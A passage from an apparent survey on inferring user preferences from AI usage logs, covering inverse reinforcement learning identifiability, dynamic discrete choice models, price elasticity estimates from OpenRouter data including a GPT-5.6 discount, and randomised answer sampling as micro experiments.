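This makes w constant. If the two success rates were equal, any w would satisfy the equation and the second situation would add nothing.

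A large change can still fail the test if it affects the wrong states. Suppose the fault damages revisions of code but not of letters, and the two kinds of task never lead to each other. The equation then puts no restriction on w for letters. We could learn from the log how much programmers value good code, but we would be as uncertain as before about the value of a good letter.

Differences in patience would also work in principle. In the revision example, we could identify the reward from two groups of users who discounted the future at different known rates, even if p never changed. But logs don't record patience, and Rawat and Rust note that researchers often simply assume a discount rate.

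How much the conditions differ also matters in practice. In the one-attempt model, B is the fall in log-odds divided by the fall in p. If sampling error in the log-odds is 0.1, a fall in p from 0.8 to 0.4 gives B to within 0.25. A fall from 0.8 to 0.78 gives it only to within 5, which is twice the value of B. Cao and colleagues note more generally that two situations can satisfy the condition and still be too alike to give a stable answer from a finite sample.

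### Predicting behaviour without knowing the reward

The definition above is hard to check when there are many states. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) reduces it to calculating the rank of a matrix. For each action a, let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the tables of transition probabilities in the two situations, and let I be the identity matrix. The matrix has one block of rows for each action, with I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side. The behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. (The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others.) In the revision example, the matrix is four by four. Its rank is 3, as required, when the success rates differ, and 2 when they are equal.

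The calculation extends to any number of situations. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random transition tables with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair passed. Real situations are more structured than random tables, and one common kind of structure makes identification impossible.

Suppose part of the state, such as whether it is exam season, changes independently of the user's actions and the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues call this an exogenous variable, which is different from an exogenous change in conditions. They proved that no number of situations can identify the reward when the state contains such a variable. For example, a student may find exam season miserable, but if it lowers the reward of every action equally, it doesn't affect the student's choices, so its effect on the reward can't be inferred from the log.

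This gap is serious for measuring wellbeing, but often not for predicting behaviour. Rolland and colleagues found that behaviour in the observed situations determines behaviour in a new one if and only if watching people there would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further.

They illustrated this with a simulated agent that crosses a grid while random wind pushes it off course. The wind is exogenous, so the reward was never fully identified. But after they observed four agents with different wind patterns, any reward that fitted all four also gave the best policy under new wind patterns. A second simulation used a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts. With two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, the matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed. The rewards that fitted still correctly predicted the firm's investment at a volatility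 of 0.6.

Identification becomes easier if the analyst can restrict what people might care about. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same two levels of volatility were enough to identify all three weights exactly. An analyst of chat logs could assume that users care only about, for example, the correctness of the text, the time it takes and the number of messages, but the result would depend on that list being complete.

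All these theorems compare different people in different situations, but Rolland and colleagues point out that observing one person would be enough if their environment changed over time, they adapted to the changes, and their reward stayed the same. Natural experiments in usage logs provide roughly this kind of evidence.

### Choosing the conditions or taking what comes

A log contains whatever changes happened to occur, whereas Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the case where an experimenter chooses each environment. They assumed that the agent always takes the best action, without the random element of the logit model. Rewards in different units then produce the same behaviour, so the aim is to recover the reward up to a constant and a scale.

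An experimenter with complete control needs very few environments. To find the best and worst states, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in one or move to its partner. Each round halves the number of candidates. The experimenter then lets the agent either stay in a middling state for certain or take a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent takes the gamble, the next one has worse odds, and if not, it has better odds. Repeating this narrows down the state's value. Because the experimenter can test all states at once, the number of environments grows only with log(n/ε), where n is the number of states and ε is the allowed error. With 1,000 states and an error of 1% of the range, the experimenter needs about 27 environments.

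Nobody has that much control over real users, so Amin and Singh also tested a case where the experimenter could only place walls in a maze. Of the maze's 100 squares, one was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They compared mazes drawn at random with mazes chosen, one at a time, to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. The table shows the largest error for any square.

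| Mazes observed | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One, using the best of many maze and method combinations | More than 5 |
| 25 drawn at random | 0.97 |
| 16 chosen for information | 0.97 |
| 25 chosen for information | 0.27 |

Variety alone brought most of the improvement, which is encouraging for work that relies on natural variation. But adding more random mazes seemed to stop helping after a while, probably because the new ones resembled earlier ones.

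Conditions in a usage log probably vary much less than random mazes do. Servers slow down at busy times every week, and the hundredth slowdown mostly repeats the first, so it makes the estimate more precise without ruling out any more explanations. Accidents also tend to affect the assistant and not the alternatives to it. A fault can make revisions fail, but nothing on the company's servers makes it harder for users to fix a paragraph by hand.

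An analyst can still choose which episodes to study based on how informative they are. Users with B = 0 ask 73% of the time whether p is 0.8, 0.75 or 0.4. Users with B = 5 ask 73% of the time when p is 0.8, 68% when it is 0.75, and 27% when it is 0.4. One severe fault is therefore more informative than many small ones, if users notice it.

### Economists already had the same model

Economists developed this model before machine-learning researchers, under the name dynamic discrete choice. In 1987, John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, extended McFadden's logit model to repeated decisions. His example was a manager deciding when to replace bus engines, where a replacement is expensive now but keeping an old engine raises costs later. Rust's method starts with a guess at the reward function, solves the manager's whole decision problem, compares the predicted choices with the real ones, and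 adjusts the reward function until the two match.

Solving the problem again for every candidate reward is slow, but Hotz and Miller found a shortcut in 1993. In the logit model, the log of the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their Q values, so an analyst can calculate these differences directly from how often people take each action. In the revision example, the log-odds of 1 mean that asking is worth one unit more than a manual fix, counting everything that follows.

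The two fields explain the randomness in people's choices differently. In Rust's model, users always choose the best action for reasons the analyst can only partly see. In the common form of inverse reinforcement learning, users receive a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, measured by its entropy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the hidden reasons follow the Gumbel distribution and both models use the same scale, they imply the same equations, policy and probability for every possible log, so usage data cannot distinguish them. The difference still matters for interpretation, because Rust's model implies that a user who makes an unusual choice had a good private reason for it, and the other model does not.

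### Assuming that one reward is known

The identification problem is also the same. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that behaviour under one set of conditions leaves one number per state unknown. Rather than using a second set of conditions, economists usually assume that they already know one action's reward in every state. They call this action the anchor and often set its reward to zero. Kang's anchor in the bus example is replacing the engine, since the price of a new engine is part of the model.

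If the anchor action in state s has a reward of zero, the earlier equations combine into

V(s) = γ Σ T(s′ | s, anchor) V(s′) − ln π(anchor | s)

Every term in this equation except V is either observed in the data or assumed, and the equation has exactly one solution. The analyst then uses V to calculate Q for the anchor action, uses Hotz and Miller's differences to get Q for the other actions, and finally calculates the rewards.

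Researchers disagree about how much this assumption matters. Kang calls it a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust describe it as "far from innocuous". Both can be right, because a wrong anchor does no harm while the transition probabilities stay the same, but when they change it can lead the model to predict even the direction of the effect wrongly. In the example with unlimited retries, suppose an analyst has data only from before the fault and sets the effort of a manual fix to zero. The model can still match the 73% of users who ask, but only by treating each request as enjoyable, with a reward of 0.74. When p falls to 0.4, the model predicts that the share who ask will rise to 88%, because failure gives users a chance to ask again, but it actually falls to 50%.

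Sometimes there is a natural anchor, an action whose reward can plausibly be fixed in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read fiction in instalments and pay for some episodes. A reader who stops gets nothing more from the story, now or later, so a reward of zero for stopping is plausible. The study's model, estimated on a control group, accurately predicted how a treatment group behaved in a field experiment.

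Closing a chat window looks similar but makes a worse anchor, because it can mean success, failure or a move to a competitor's assistant. If the analyst gives all three a value of zero, the estimated rewards for everything users did before they left will also be wrong.

### What newer estimators add

Older methods need an estimate of every transition probability, which is impossible to obtain when the state is a conversation that will never recur word for word. Several recent methods avoid this by using the observed sequence of events directly. Rawat and Rust describe one by Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

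Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, drop that restriction and represent the values with a neural network. The log records only one next state for each step, not the average over all possible next states. Minimising the squared error with that one state gives a biased answer even with unlimited data, because the error then includes the natural spread in what happens next. This favours value functions that make the possible next states look more alike than they are. To correct for this, Kang and colleagues train a second network to estimate the average next value, then subtract the spread. They proved that the procedure converges to the right answer under certain conditions, and it matched or beat existing methods in simulations of Rust's bus problem, including versions with very large numbers of states. The procedure still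 needs an anchor action.

An analyst can still compare policies without an anchor. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the artificial reward r = ln π gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities don't change. In the one-attempt example at p = 0.8, always asking is worth one unit more than always fixing the text by hand, whether B is 0 or 5. The paper's method also produces valid confidence intervals when the estimates come from flexible machine learning. For questions that need the reward itself, the paper replaces the anchor with a broader assumption about the average reward under some reference policy. This could suit cases where no single action has an obvious value.

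Another approach, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, is designed to separate the part of people's behaviour that reflects immediate reward from the part that reflects the future. Fu, Luo and Levine introduced it in 2018 and tested it on a simulated four-legged robot. When they disabled two of its legs, the robot used the learned reward to develop a new way of crawling, while a robot trained by imitation failed completely. Kang shows that the method's guarantee requires, among other things, that the reward depend only on the state and that each action have a certain outcome. A dislike of manual work violates the first requirement, and a revision that works 80% of the time violates the second.

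With these methods, researchers can work with larger states, make fewer assumptions about the form of the reward and calculate reliable error bars. Every method still requires either a second set of conditions or some outside knowledge of the reward.

### Does a chat log meet the assumptions?

Inverse reinforcement learning has worked on at least one very large usage log. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off time, distance, hills and scenery, and that this improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. A traveller's position on the road network describes their state well, and a left turn leads to a known street. In a conversation with an assistant, the user's state is much harder to describe and the effect of each message is much harder to predict.

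The theorems require users to have the same reward function in both conditions. Suppose the fault happens in exam week, when users are busier and dislike manual work 0.5 more than usual. Half of them ask, as before, but the true value of B is 3.75, and an analyst who ignores the exams will estimate 2.5. If the log includes dates, the analyst can treat exam week as a separate state with its own rewards, but this requires two different success rates within exam week. The mix of users can also change if those who care most about good text leave when revisions get worse.

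They also require known transition probabilities. An operator knows when it changed a model but doesn't automatically know how often revisions succeeded, so someone has to judge from the text whether each revision fixed the problem. That judgement should match the user's own. Counting a revision as successful because the user stopped asking would be circular, since asking is the behaviour the model is meant to explain. Users must also know the probabilities, which is most plausible for frequent users some time after a large, visible change.

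The hardest requirement is a complete record of the state. A log contains the conversation but not the deadline, the document on the user's screen or the colleague who could help. The standard model treats these missing factors as noise drawn anew at every step. But a deadline lasts for the whole conversation, so a user in a hurry will keep asking for revisions. An analyst who doesn't see the deadline may mistake haste for a lasting dislike of manual work. Rawat and Rust call the assumption of fresh noise restrictive and say that economists make it mainly to keep computation manageable. Methods that relax this assumption exist but are slow.

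Longer goals make all these problems worse. Someone learning Spanish over a year passes through many states that the log doesn't record, and researchers can rarely follow one person for that long in the public logs. The approach is most promising for narrow decisions such as asking for a revision, where a task lasts a few minutes, reviewers can judge whether each attempt worked, and users notice within a few tries that the odds of success have changed.

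## What do price changes show about what users value?

Price changes provide some of the varied conditions that inverse reinforcement learning needs. Prices also show how much money a person gave up for the option they chose.

Without prices, we can infer utility from choices only in arbitrary units. In the earlier example, one group picked the better of two models 73% of the time and a second group 62%, but we could not tell from the log whether the second group cared less or was more erratic. Suppose the two models cost the same at first and the better one then becomes more expensive. If both groups split evenly between the models once the price gap reaches $1 per million tokens, both value the better model's advantage at that amount, and the second group is just more erratic. If the second group already splits evenly at a gap of 50 cents, it values the advantage half as much.

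If utility is a × quality − b × price, a person would pay up to a/b dollars for one more unit of quality. This ratio is their willingness to pay, and the noise in their choices cancels out of it. But a dollar matters less to a bank than to a student, so differences in willingness to pay reflect budgets as well as tastes.

### Why price is usually confounded

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, takes the heavy use of some expensive models as a sign that users will pay more for a much better model. This is plausible, but it doesn't tell us how usage would change if one of those models became more expensive. Sellers charge more for what people want, so good models tend to have both high prices and many users. Comparing models therefore mixes the effect of price with the effect of quality.

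Comparing one model with itself over time can be just as misleading. Suppose a 10% price rise on its own would cut use by about 9%. If the seller raises the price by 10% during exam season, when demand is 30% higher at any given price, use rises by about 18% (1.3 / 1.1 ≈ 1.18). An analyst who ignored exam season would wrongly conclude that users prefer higher prices.

Economists call a price endogenous when it depends on the same unobserved factors as demand. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) concludes that old logs are usually not enough to learn the effect of price, because companies chose their prices according to how much users valued the product.

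One remedy is to instrument for price, classically with a supplier's cost. If electricity becomes more expensive near one data centre, the company there may raise its prices even though its customers' needs haven't changed. Another remedy is to compare different prices for the same product.

### One model, many hosts

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-source model and sell access to it, so several companies often host the same model at different prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used these price differences to estimate the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use for a 1% change in price. They collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter's public pages. This method does not work for closed-source models, because different hosts charge almost identical prices for them.

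Suppose hosts A and B both charge $1 for the same model and each serves 100 units a day. A cuts its price to 90 cents. The next day A serves 120 units and B serves 108, perhaps because the model was in the news. If A would also have grown by 8% without the price cut, the cut raised its use by a factor of 1.20 / 1.08 = 1.11. The elasticity is ln(1.11) / ln(1/0.9) = 1.

This method is called differences-in-differences. The effect on A is

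(ln A after − ln A before) − (ln B after − ln B before)

It mainly assumes that A and B would have grown at the same rate without the price change, which economists call parallel trends, and that the change at A does not affect B.

Demirer and colleagues applied the same idea to 32,539 observations, each covering one host of one model on one day. Their preferred regression is

ln(tokens) = −e × ln(price) + speed and other features + model-day effect + model-host effect + error

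where e is the elasticity. The model-day effect absorbs anything that changes demand for a model at every host, such as news coverage. The model-host effect absorbs lasting differences between hosts, such as a better reputation. What remains is a host changing its price relative to others that sell the same model.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) repeated these regressions in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, using more detailed data licensed from OpenRouter. The table shows both sets of elasticities. A negative number means use was higher when the price was higher.

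| What the regression holds constant | Demirer and colleagues | Borri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| The model-day and model-host effects | 1.11 | −0.28 |

In both studies the elasticity roughly doubles when the regression compares hosts of the same model, as we would expect if good models are both expensive and popular. But the new estimate is well below the earlier preferred estimate of 1.11. It is imprecise, but even the top of its 95% range is only about 0.4. The two datasets cover different periods, which may explain some of the gap.

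Demirer and colleagues call their estimates preliminary and say they "cannot fully eliminate" price endogeneity. For example, a host might cut its price because it has just lost a large customer, which would make price cuts look less effective than they are. Heavy use also slows a host down, so use affects speed, which is one of the features in the regression.

An elasticity measured this way is also a poor measure of total demand. Suppose A's price cut moves 5 units of use from B to A without adding any new use. A then serves 105 units and B serves 95, and the formula gives an elasticity of 0.95, although total use is still 200. The second assumption fails here, and the comparison counts each switch twice, as a gain for A and a loss for B.

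This matters for the debate about the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use increases its total consumption. More efficient models would increase total computing only if the elasticity of total demand were above one. Demirer and colleagues reason that if the elasticity for a single host is barely above one, the elasticity for the whole market must be lower, so the paradox is unlikely in the short run. They leave open whether it appears over several years, as companies find new uses for AI.

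They also had records of firms' use of Microsoft's Azure cloud service from July 2023 to June 2025. In any month, more than half of the firms used only one model, and most of the others did nearly all their work with one. Many firms would therefore need time to respond to a price change, because they would have to change an established system. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a later version of the paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, and its abstract no longer mentions an elasticity.

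### The search for an instrument

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a New York University thesis, Lisk (2026) wanted to include closed-source models, but their prices hardly ever change. Changes over time in individual models' prices made up only 0.02% of the total price variation in his data, and the rest was differences between models. He therefore combined models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models, and used the average price paid for each. Changes over time then made up 23% of the variation.

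The drawback is that some of these price changes come from users switching models rather than sellers changing their prices. Suppose a product consists of a $1 model and a $3 model with equal use, so the average price is $2. If half of the $3 model's users move to the $1 model, the average falls to $1.50.

To deal with this and with endogeneity, Lisk used instruments based on competition, such as the number of rival products and the quality of the company's other products. More rivals should push prices down. The instruments predict prices well, but they must also be unrelated to unobserved demand. They wouldn't be if companies launch products where demand is already growing. Lisk used a nested logit model, with open-source models in one group and closed-source models in the other, and estimated an average elasticity of 0.78.

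That number depends on the assumed size of the whole market, including people who buy AI elsewhere and so don't appear in the data. Lisk assumed the market was twice the use he observed. The elasticity is 1.10 if it was 1.5 times the observed use, and 1.21 if it was 2.5 times. A more stable result is that when a product's price rises, substitution towards other products in the same group is more than ten times as strong as substitution towards the other group.

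In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tested two more instruments on weekly OpenRouter data and rejected both. One was based on the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 had just released models about ten times cheaper than existing ones. This would have been a good natural experiment if it had forced expensive rivals to cut their prices, but they barely changed them. The instrument still passed the standard test of strength, but only because models that were expensive before DeepSeek's release were also expensive after it. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test as if the release had happened in other eight-week windows, the instrument looked strong in all 26 of them and usually gave similar results, because it was only repeating the old comparison between expensive and cheap models.

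The other instrument was the price that independent hosts charged for models of a similar size, which should follow the cost of computing. It helped explain why some models cost more than others, but not why any one model's price changed.

Zhang and colleagues therefore treat their main elasticity of about 0.7 as a description of how use varies with price across similar models. They also estimated how use responded when individual companies changed their list prices, and found an elasticity of 0.87, with a range from 0.36 to 1.49. This calculation allows for slow reactions, since they estimate that only about 12% of buyers reconsider their choice of model in any week. By that estimate, studies of daily price changes miss most of the eventual response.

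Sellers' pricing suggests that the true elasticity is higher. At an elasticity of 0.7, raising prices by 10% would reduce use by about 6%, so revenue would rise by 3% and computing costs would fall. A profit-maximising company would therefore keep raising its prices until the elasticity was above one. From typical profit margins, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the price coefficient (roughly the elasticity, for a model with a small market share) should be between 1.4 and 1.9. Lisk suggests instead that companies keep prices low to attract customers who will later find it hard to leave. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the data how much each contributes.

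This uncertainty also affects estimates of willingness to pay. Zhang and colleagues measure a model's capability by its benchmark scores and estimate a demand coefficient of 2.74 per standard deviation of capability. If the price coefficient is 0.69, buyers would pay exp(2.74/0.69), or 53 times as much, for a model one standard deviation better, but if it is 1.87, they would pay only 4 times as much. These buyers value capability, but we can't say how much money it is worth to them until somebody measures the effect of price more reliably.

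### Which uses pay for better models

It may be easier to learn which tasks people value capability for than to estimate that value in dollars. OpenRouter sorts a sample of requests into categories, and Demirer and colleagues compared the models people used in each category during one month in late 2025. On a benchmark index where the best models scored just over 0.7, the models used averaged 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Prices varied even more, with users paying an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens for search engine optimisation, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work.

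Demirer and colleagues conclude that users value capability much more for some uses than for others. But the price someone paid is only a lower limit on what they would have paid. A law firm that spends 16 cents may have found that a cheap model is good enough, or it may be getting something it values at $5.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly capability affects the choice of model in each category, holding price constant. One standard deviation of extra capability multiplied a model's use, relative to alternatives outside the sample, by about 21 in programming, 6 in search engine optimisation and 1.7 in trivia. Search engine optimisation had high spending but only a middling effect, so average spending seems to be a poor guide here to how much users care about capability.

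These estimates assume that users are equally sensitive to price in every category, because a single instrument can't identify twelve separate price effects. They also have a problem of scale. Programmers may just choose less erratically than trivia players, for example because they test several models before picking one. Reliable estimates of the price effect in each category would solve this problem.

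### The GPT-5.6 discount

Some prices changed far more in the summer of 2026 than in any of these regressions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family had three models, which the company described as the flagship (Sol), "a balanced model for everyday work" (Terra) and a fast, affordable model (Luna) (quoted in Willison, 2026). From 27 July to 14 August, customers could buy Terra and Luna through OpenRouter at half price. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices, by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. So for most of this period, Luna cost 90% less than at launch and Terra cost 60% less, while Sol's price stayed the same.

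OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the discount with average daily use from 8 to 26 July. Each elasticity in the table is the logarithm of the factor by which use changed, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the price changed. For Luna, this is ln(13.8) / ln(10) = 1.14. The last column divides the factor for use by Sol's before taking the logarithm, as in difference-in-differences.

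| Model | Price compared with launch | Use compared with before | Elasticity | Elasticity, net of Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 times | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times | 1.88 | 1.77 |
| Sol | 100% | 1.11 times | – | – |

Both elasticities are above one, so customers spent more in total on these models after their prices fell. At the lowest prices, spending was 13.8 × 0.1 = 1.38 times its earlier level for Luna and 5.6 × 0.4 = 2.24 times for Terra. The discount was only 50% for the first three days, and adjusting for this changes the last column to about 1.2 for Luna and 1.8 for Terra.

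### Does the comparison with Sol work?

All three models had launched on 9 July, only 18 days before the discount on Terra and Luna began. Developers were still building these two models into their products, so use of both would probably have grown without a discount. Comparing them with Sol removes this growth only if use of all three would have grown at the same rate. That is doubtful, because people may try a flagship model immediately but take weeks to move routine work to a cheap one. Analysts normally check this assumption against earlier trends, but here they had less than three weeks of history.

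Based on the spending figures, Luna's true elasticity is below one if its use would have grown by more than 38% without the price change. For Terra, the threshold is 124%. Luna's result is therefore fragile, while Terra's is somewhat safer.

Sol, the control, is also a substitute for the other two models. Some customers probably moved work from Sol to the cheaper models. If so, Sol would have grown by more than 11% without the discount, and the elasticities are too high. But OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) suggested using Sol to plan a coding task and Luna to carry it out, so Luna's lower price could have increased demand for Sol. The same announcement introduced a faster mode for Sol, which could also have increased demand. Either effect would make the elasticities too low.

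Other companies' models are not a clean alternative. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three quarters of that gain came out of the share held by OpenAI's competitors. OpenRouter also reports that use of competitors' models rose slightly over the same period, so their smaller share doesn't show that customers left them, though OpenRouter presents it as competitive displacement. Some of Terra and Luna's new use was probably work that nobody would have paid for at the old prices.

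OpenAI said its models had become cheaper to run. If that was why it cut prices, the cuts would be close to an ideal cost-based instrument. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that the company was also under pressure from cheaper Chinese models, and that cuts usually come months after a launch, while these came after three weeks. OpenAI quantified two savings, a 20% lower cost of serving and more than 15% better efficiency in generating tokens. Both are much smaller than Luna's 80% price cut, so cost was probably not the only reason. A widely reported price cut also advertises the models, so some customers may have come because of the publicity rather than the lower price.

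### What happened when the discount ended

The half-price offer ended on 15 August, doubling the prices of Luna and Terra. OpenAI's list-price cuts were permanent, so Luna rose from 10% to 20% of its launch price and Terra from 40% to 80%. If the elasticities in the table were right, use should have fallen by 53% for Luna and 71% for Terra, but combined use of the two models over the next six days was 1.38 times its average during the discount.

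Delayed switching or the underlying growth of new models could explain this, even if customers did not prefer the higher price. If only 12% of buyers reconsider their choice each week, as Zhang and colleagues estimate, about a third of the eventual response to a price cut would happen within three weeks. Developers who decided in early August to move to Luna might have finished the work after the offer ended, when Luna still cost 80% less than at launch. Either explanation would also make the rise in use during the discount a poor measure of how much customers care about price.

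The average also combines customers who behaved very differently. More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the discount. Only 32% used either model in the six days afterwards, and 18% used them at least as much as before. Most customers therefore either left when the price rose or had only been trying the models out. Total token use still rose, which OpenRouter said was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers. An elasticity based on tokens mainly describes these large customers, whose plans may have had little to do with the discount.

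The best evidence that the discount itself mattered comes from Sol, whose use jumped at once when it got its own 50% discount on 17 August. By then Sol was more than five weeks old and its use had been steady, so launch growth is a less likely explanation. It seems safe to conclude that large discounts increase use on OpenRouter, but not that the elasticity is 1.1, 1.8 or even above one.

A randomised discount would give a much clearer answer. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing* recommends randomising prices within a safe range, separately for each type of customer and each period, so that analysts compare similar customers in the same period. It adds that the log must record whether the customer saw the offer. Otherwise, the analyst would count a page that failed to load as a refusal to buy.

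### When software does the choosing

OpenRouter's software, rather than the customer, makes some of the choices in these data. A customer can specify a host or let the software choose one, and the software takes price into account. Demirer and colleagues warn that some of the price sensitivity they measured may come from this software.

The effect could be large. Suppose two hosts offer the same model, and the software divides requests in proportion to 1/price². At equal prices, each host gets half of the requests. If one host cuts its price by 1%, its share rises by about 1%, which gives an elasticity of one. The customers have not made any decision and may not know that the price has changed, so this elasticity reflects only the exponent in the software's formula.

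The same thing can happen between models. When OpenAI cut its prices in July, LLM Gateway, another service that passes on requests, told customers that its cost-based routing already used the new prices and that they didn't need to change anything. Choosing such a router shows that a customer cares about cost in general, but the customer didn't compare Luna with its rivals. A better log would record whether a person or a program picked the model, so that analysts could estimate the two kinds of choice separately.

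### Tokens and the people behind them

Even when a person chooses, that person is usually a developer rather than the user who reads the answers. OpenRouter's customers are mostly businesses and programmers who build AI into their own products. Suppose a language-learning app costs $20 a month and uses $2 worth of tokens per student. If the token price halves, the developer saves $1 per student, or 5% of the subscription price, and may then switch to a better model or add longer explanations. The students never see the token price, so the change in token use doesn't show how much they value a better explanation.

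Tokens are also a poor measure of how much work gets done. Borri and colleagues found that by April 2026 about half of all tokens on OpenRouter came from requests in which a model used an outside tool, such as a search engine, up from almost none in 2024. One instruction to such a system can set off many requests. When tokens become cheaper, a developer might let the system make five attempts at a task instead of one, which uses five times as many tokens even if users ask for the same things.

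Price can reveal more about end users when they pay for each use, but many consumer services charge a flat monthly fee, so an extra question costs nothing. OpenAI's price cut still affected some of these subscribers. Subscription fees for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex stayed the same, but work done with Terra and Luna now used fewer of a subscriber's credits. OpenAI could check its logs to see whether subscribers then moved tasks to these models. Such a move would be closer to a choice by the person who wanted the answer.

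## Can the randomness in a model's own answers serve as an experiment?

Sellers change prices only occasionally and usually for a commercial reason, whereas a language model's answers vary all the time without anyone deciding that they should. The model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software draws one at random. A model asked how to get red wine out of a wool jumper might start with "Blot" 60% of the time and "Here" 40% of the time. The answer that starts with "Blot" may end after two sentences, while the one that starts with "Here" may become a list of nine steps.

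The probabilities depend on the prompt, so hard questions may get long answers more often than easy ones. But given those probabilities, the draw is unrelated to what the user wants, which makes it exogenous. Sampling therefore resembles the engineers' coin toss between short and long answers, except that the odds vary by prompt and an ordinary log doesn't record them. If the operator sets the software to always take the most likely token, there is no random draw to use as an experiment.

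### Experiments on one person at a time

Athey and colleagues call each of these exchanges a micro experiment, because it has only one participant. A drug trial gives the same pill to hundreds of people, but two users of a chatbot may never face the same pair of possible answers. An ordinary log contains only the answer the user saw. Athey and colleagues propose also logging an answer that the service could have shown but didn't, and the probability of showing that answer relative to the one the user saw. The method works without the user's reaction to the unseen answer, which nobody can log.

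Suppose a service drafts two answers to each prompt and tosses a fair coin to decide which one to show. After 2,000 conversations, the log looks like this (the figures are invented):

| Drafts | Conversations | Short answers accepted | Long answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both short | 900 | 720 of 900 (80%) | – |
| Both long | 300 | – | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| One of each | 800 | 260 of 400 (65%) | 220 of 400 (55%) |
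| All | 2,000 | 980 of 1,300 (75%) | 340 of 700 (49%) |

An ordinary log would contain only the data in the bottom row, where short answers are about 27 points ahead. In the third row, where the coin flip alone determined which length the user saw, short answers are 10 points ahead, with a 95% range from about 3 to 17 points.

To state the general result, let V be 1 if the user saw a short answer and 0 if they saw a long one. Let V′ be the same for the unseen draft, and let Y be 1 if the user accepted the answer. Athey and colleagues prove that

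average effect = E[Y | V = 1, V′ = 0] − E[Y | V = 0, V′ = 1]

where E[Y | …] is the average of Y over the conversations that meet the condition. The proof depends on the coin. It split the 800 conversations at random, so both halves contain about the same share of hard questions, impatient people and urgent deadlines, whether or not the log records any of these. The 55% acceptance rate for long answers is therefore a fair estimate of what the other half would have done if they had seen long answers too. The analyst doesn't need to know why the model wrote short drafts for some people and long ones for others.

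The theorem also covers features that come in degrees. The analyst can use any measure of the difference between two answers that changes sign when the answers swap places, such as the difference in word count. They would then compare users who saw an answer 100 words shorter than the other with users who saw one 100 words longer.

Athey and colleagues suggest using the same design to compare two models. Both models draft an answer, the service shows one at random, and the user rates it. Unlike visitors to the French government site, these users don't have to read two long answers side by side.

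### Why matching pairs don't count

The calculation leaves out the 1,200 of the 2,000 conversations in which the drafts were both short or both long, because the coin flip could not change which length the user saw. The 900 conversations with two short drafts show how people react to short answers on questions that tend to get them, but not how the same people would have reacted to long ones. Comparing the 80% for two short drafts with the 40% for two long drafts would mostly compare easy questions with hard ones.

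Counting the effect as zero in these conversations is no better, because the average over all 2,000 would then be 10 × 0.4 = 4 points, which depends on how often the drafts match.

Matching pairs are still useful for a check that Athey and colleagues call a placebo test. An unseen draft can't affect the user, so it should not help to predict what they do. Among users who saw a short answer, 80% accepted it if the unseen draft was also short, and 65% if it was long. Among users who saw a long answer, the figures were 55% and 40%. In both groups, acceptance was 15 points higher when the unseen draft was short. This gap must come from the kinds of question and user that tend to get short drafts. If it remains after the analyst adjusts for difficulty as judged from the text, there is another confounder.

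### When the odds are unequal

Some services are more likely to show one draft than the other. Suppose 400 of the 800 differing pairs answer easy questions and 400 answer hard ones. Ranking software shows the short draft 80% of the time for easy questions and 20% of the time for hard ones.

| | Short answers accepted | Long answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 256 of 320 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
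| Hard questions | 40 of 80 (50%) | 128 of 320 (40%) |
| Total | 296 of 400 (74%) | 184 of 400 (46%) |

The difference is 10 points for each kind of question but 28 points when the two kinds are combined, because the software showed most of the short answers to people with easy questions. To correct this, the analyst divides each outcome by the probability of showing the draft the user saw. The accepted short answers then count as 256/0.8 + 40/0.2 = 520, and the accepted long ones as 56/0.2 + 128/0.8 = 440. These are 65% and 55% of the 800 pairs, so the effect is again 10 points. The analyst needs only the probabilities for each pair and doesn't have to know which questions were hard.

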